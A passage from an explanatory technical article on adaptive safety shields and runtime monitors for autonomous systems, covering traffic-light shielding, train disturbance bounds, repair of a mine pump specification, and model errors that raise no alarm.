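In the second case study, a car first crosses an intersection with another car in it and then passes a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The algorithm restores the full set of candidate models at the start of each part. The pedestrian may stay on the sidewalk or step into the crosswalk, and the car has to be ready for both. No candidate model has the pedestrian step into the road anywhere else, as the woman in Tempe did. Fulton and Platzer designed the experiments for sets that contain the true model, so the results show that the algorithm works under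 that condition, but not how often designers would include the true model.

### Rebuilding the shield

Other methods revise the model during operation instead of choosing among prepared ones. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (Pranger et al., 2020) applies this to traffic lights, using a shield that overrides a junction's normal controller when the queues become too uneven. The abstract model counts the cars waiting on each of four roads and at first treats all queues of three or more cars alike. Every 500 seconds, the program re-estimates the model's probabilities, distinguishes between longer queue lengths if any have appeared, and computes a new shield.

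In a simulation, 65% of the traffic shifted to one road after 500 seconds, and a controller with fixed timings caused long queues. The adaptive shields reduced the total waiting time by orders of magnitude. Improvements were similar at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki after the researchers blocked part of a highway. However, shields with a higher penalty for overriding the controller needed several updates before they began to help. That delay is tolerable when drivers only wait a few minutes longer, but a method that needs several updates to recognise weak brakes would be useless for the car.

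The researchers also suggest recomputing the shield only when a statistical test detects a change in the average queue length. Their method assumes that the transition graph is known, which is reasonable at a junction, where only a few cars can arrive at once. It also discounts old observations quickly. With the setting in their experiments, an observation's weight falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%, after five more visits to the same state with the same action. This helps the shield follow changing traffic, but a shield against rare accidents would soon lose its only evidence of them.

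*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a shield that starts strict and becomes more permissive, which is the safer direction. In one example, unknown disturbances affect a train's acceleration. The shield starts with wide bounds on the disturbances and narrows the bounds as measurements come in. One proof covers every value within the original bounds, so nobody has to redo it when they narrow. The equations stay fixed, so the method can correct a wrong value in them but can't add an effect they leave out.

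Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, change the logical assumptions themselves. They use a mine with a pump. The pump has to run when the water is high, and it has to be off when there is methane, which could explode. The designer assumes that the two never happen together:

```
requirement:  G(high water → X pump on)
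requirement:  G(methane → X pump off)
assumption:   G(not (high water and methane))
```

If sensors report high water and methane at the same time, the assumption is false, and the pump would have to be both on and off at the next step to meet the requirements. The system pauses the agent and starts a repair. A program that learns logical rules from examples first weakens the assumption until it allows what just happened. Another program then checks whether a shield can still meet the requirements. If no shield can, as in this case, the first program also weakens a requirement, and the system computes a new shield.

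The result is a consistent specification that people can read to see what was given up. But the mine keeps filling with water during the repair, and there may be no good option left. One repair would let the mine flood whenever there is methane, while another would let the pump run and risk an explosion. The three lines above don't specify which is worse, so a designer should decide in advance. Georgescu and colleagues report perfect logical compliance and near-optimal reward in the mine and in the video game *Seaquest*. But if a repair has weakened a requirement, an agent can comply fully with the new specification and still do something the old one prohibited.

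### Errors that raise no alarm

All these responses depend on an observation that contradicts the model, but some errors never produce one. A monitor checks only the variables in the model. ModelPlex explicitly allows all other variables to change in any way, which is correct if they don't matter. If hot water opens a relief valve that the tank model omits, the monitor can still detect that the level is falling too fast. But if a machine reverses towards a person whom the model omits, every modelled position and speed can match the predictions.

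A conservative model makes this problem worse because it permits more behaviour, so fewer observations can contradict it. In the first water tank example, the level may stay the same indefinitely with the valve open, because the inflow can be as low as 1 litre per second while people draw 1 litre per second. It may also stay the same with the valve closed if nobody draws water. A gauge stuck at 50 litres would therefore never contradict the model, even if the tank were overflowing. Mitsch and Platzer's tank model predicts an exact level, so it would expose the same fault at the first reading after any nonzero flow.

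Wrong probabilities don't trigger a model monitor either. If the model gives an action a 2% chance of an accident and the true figure is 10%, each accident is still an event the model allows. A statistical test can detect the difference, but only by counting accidents that have already happened. Under the model, the probability of four or more accidents in 50 trials is about 2%, so a designer might reasonably set the alarm to go off at the fourth accident.

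If the model is missing a transition that leads straight to an accident, the agent gets no warning. In the earlier example of an unmodelled crash with a probability of 0.001 per step, the crash is the first observation that contradicts the model. The weak brakes can be noticed before an accident because their effect is gradual and a driver can test them far from any obstacle. But a test on dry asphalt provides no evidence about a patch of ice further on.
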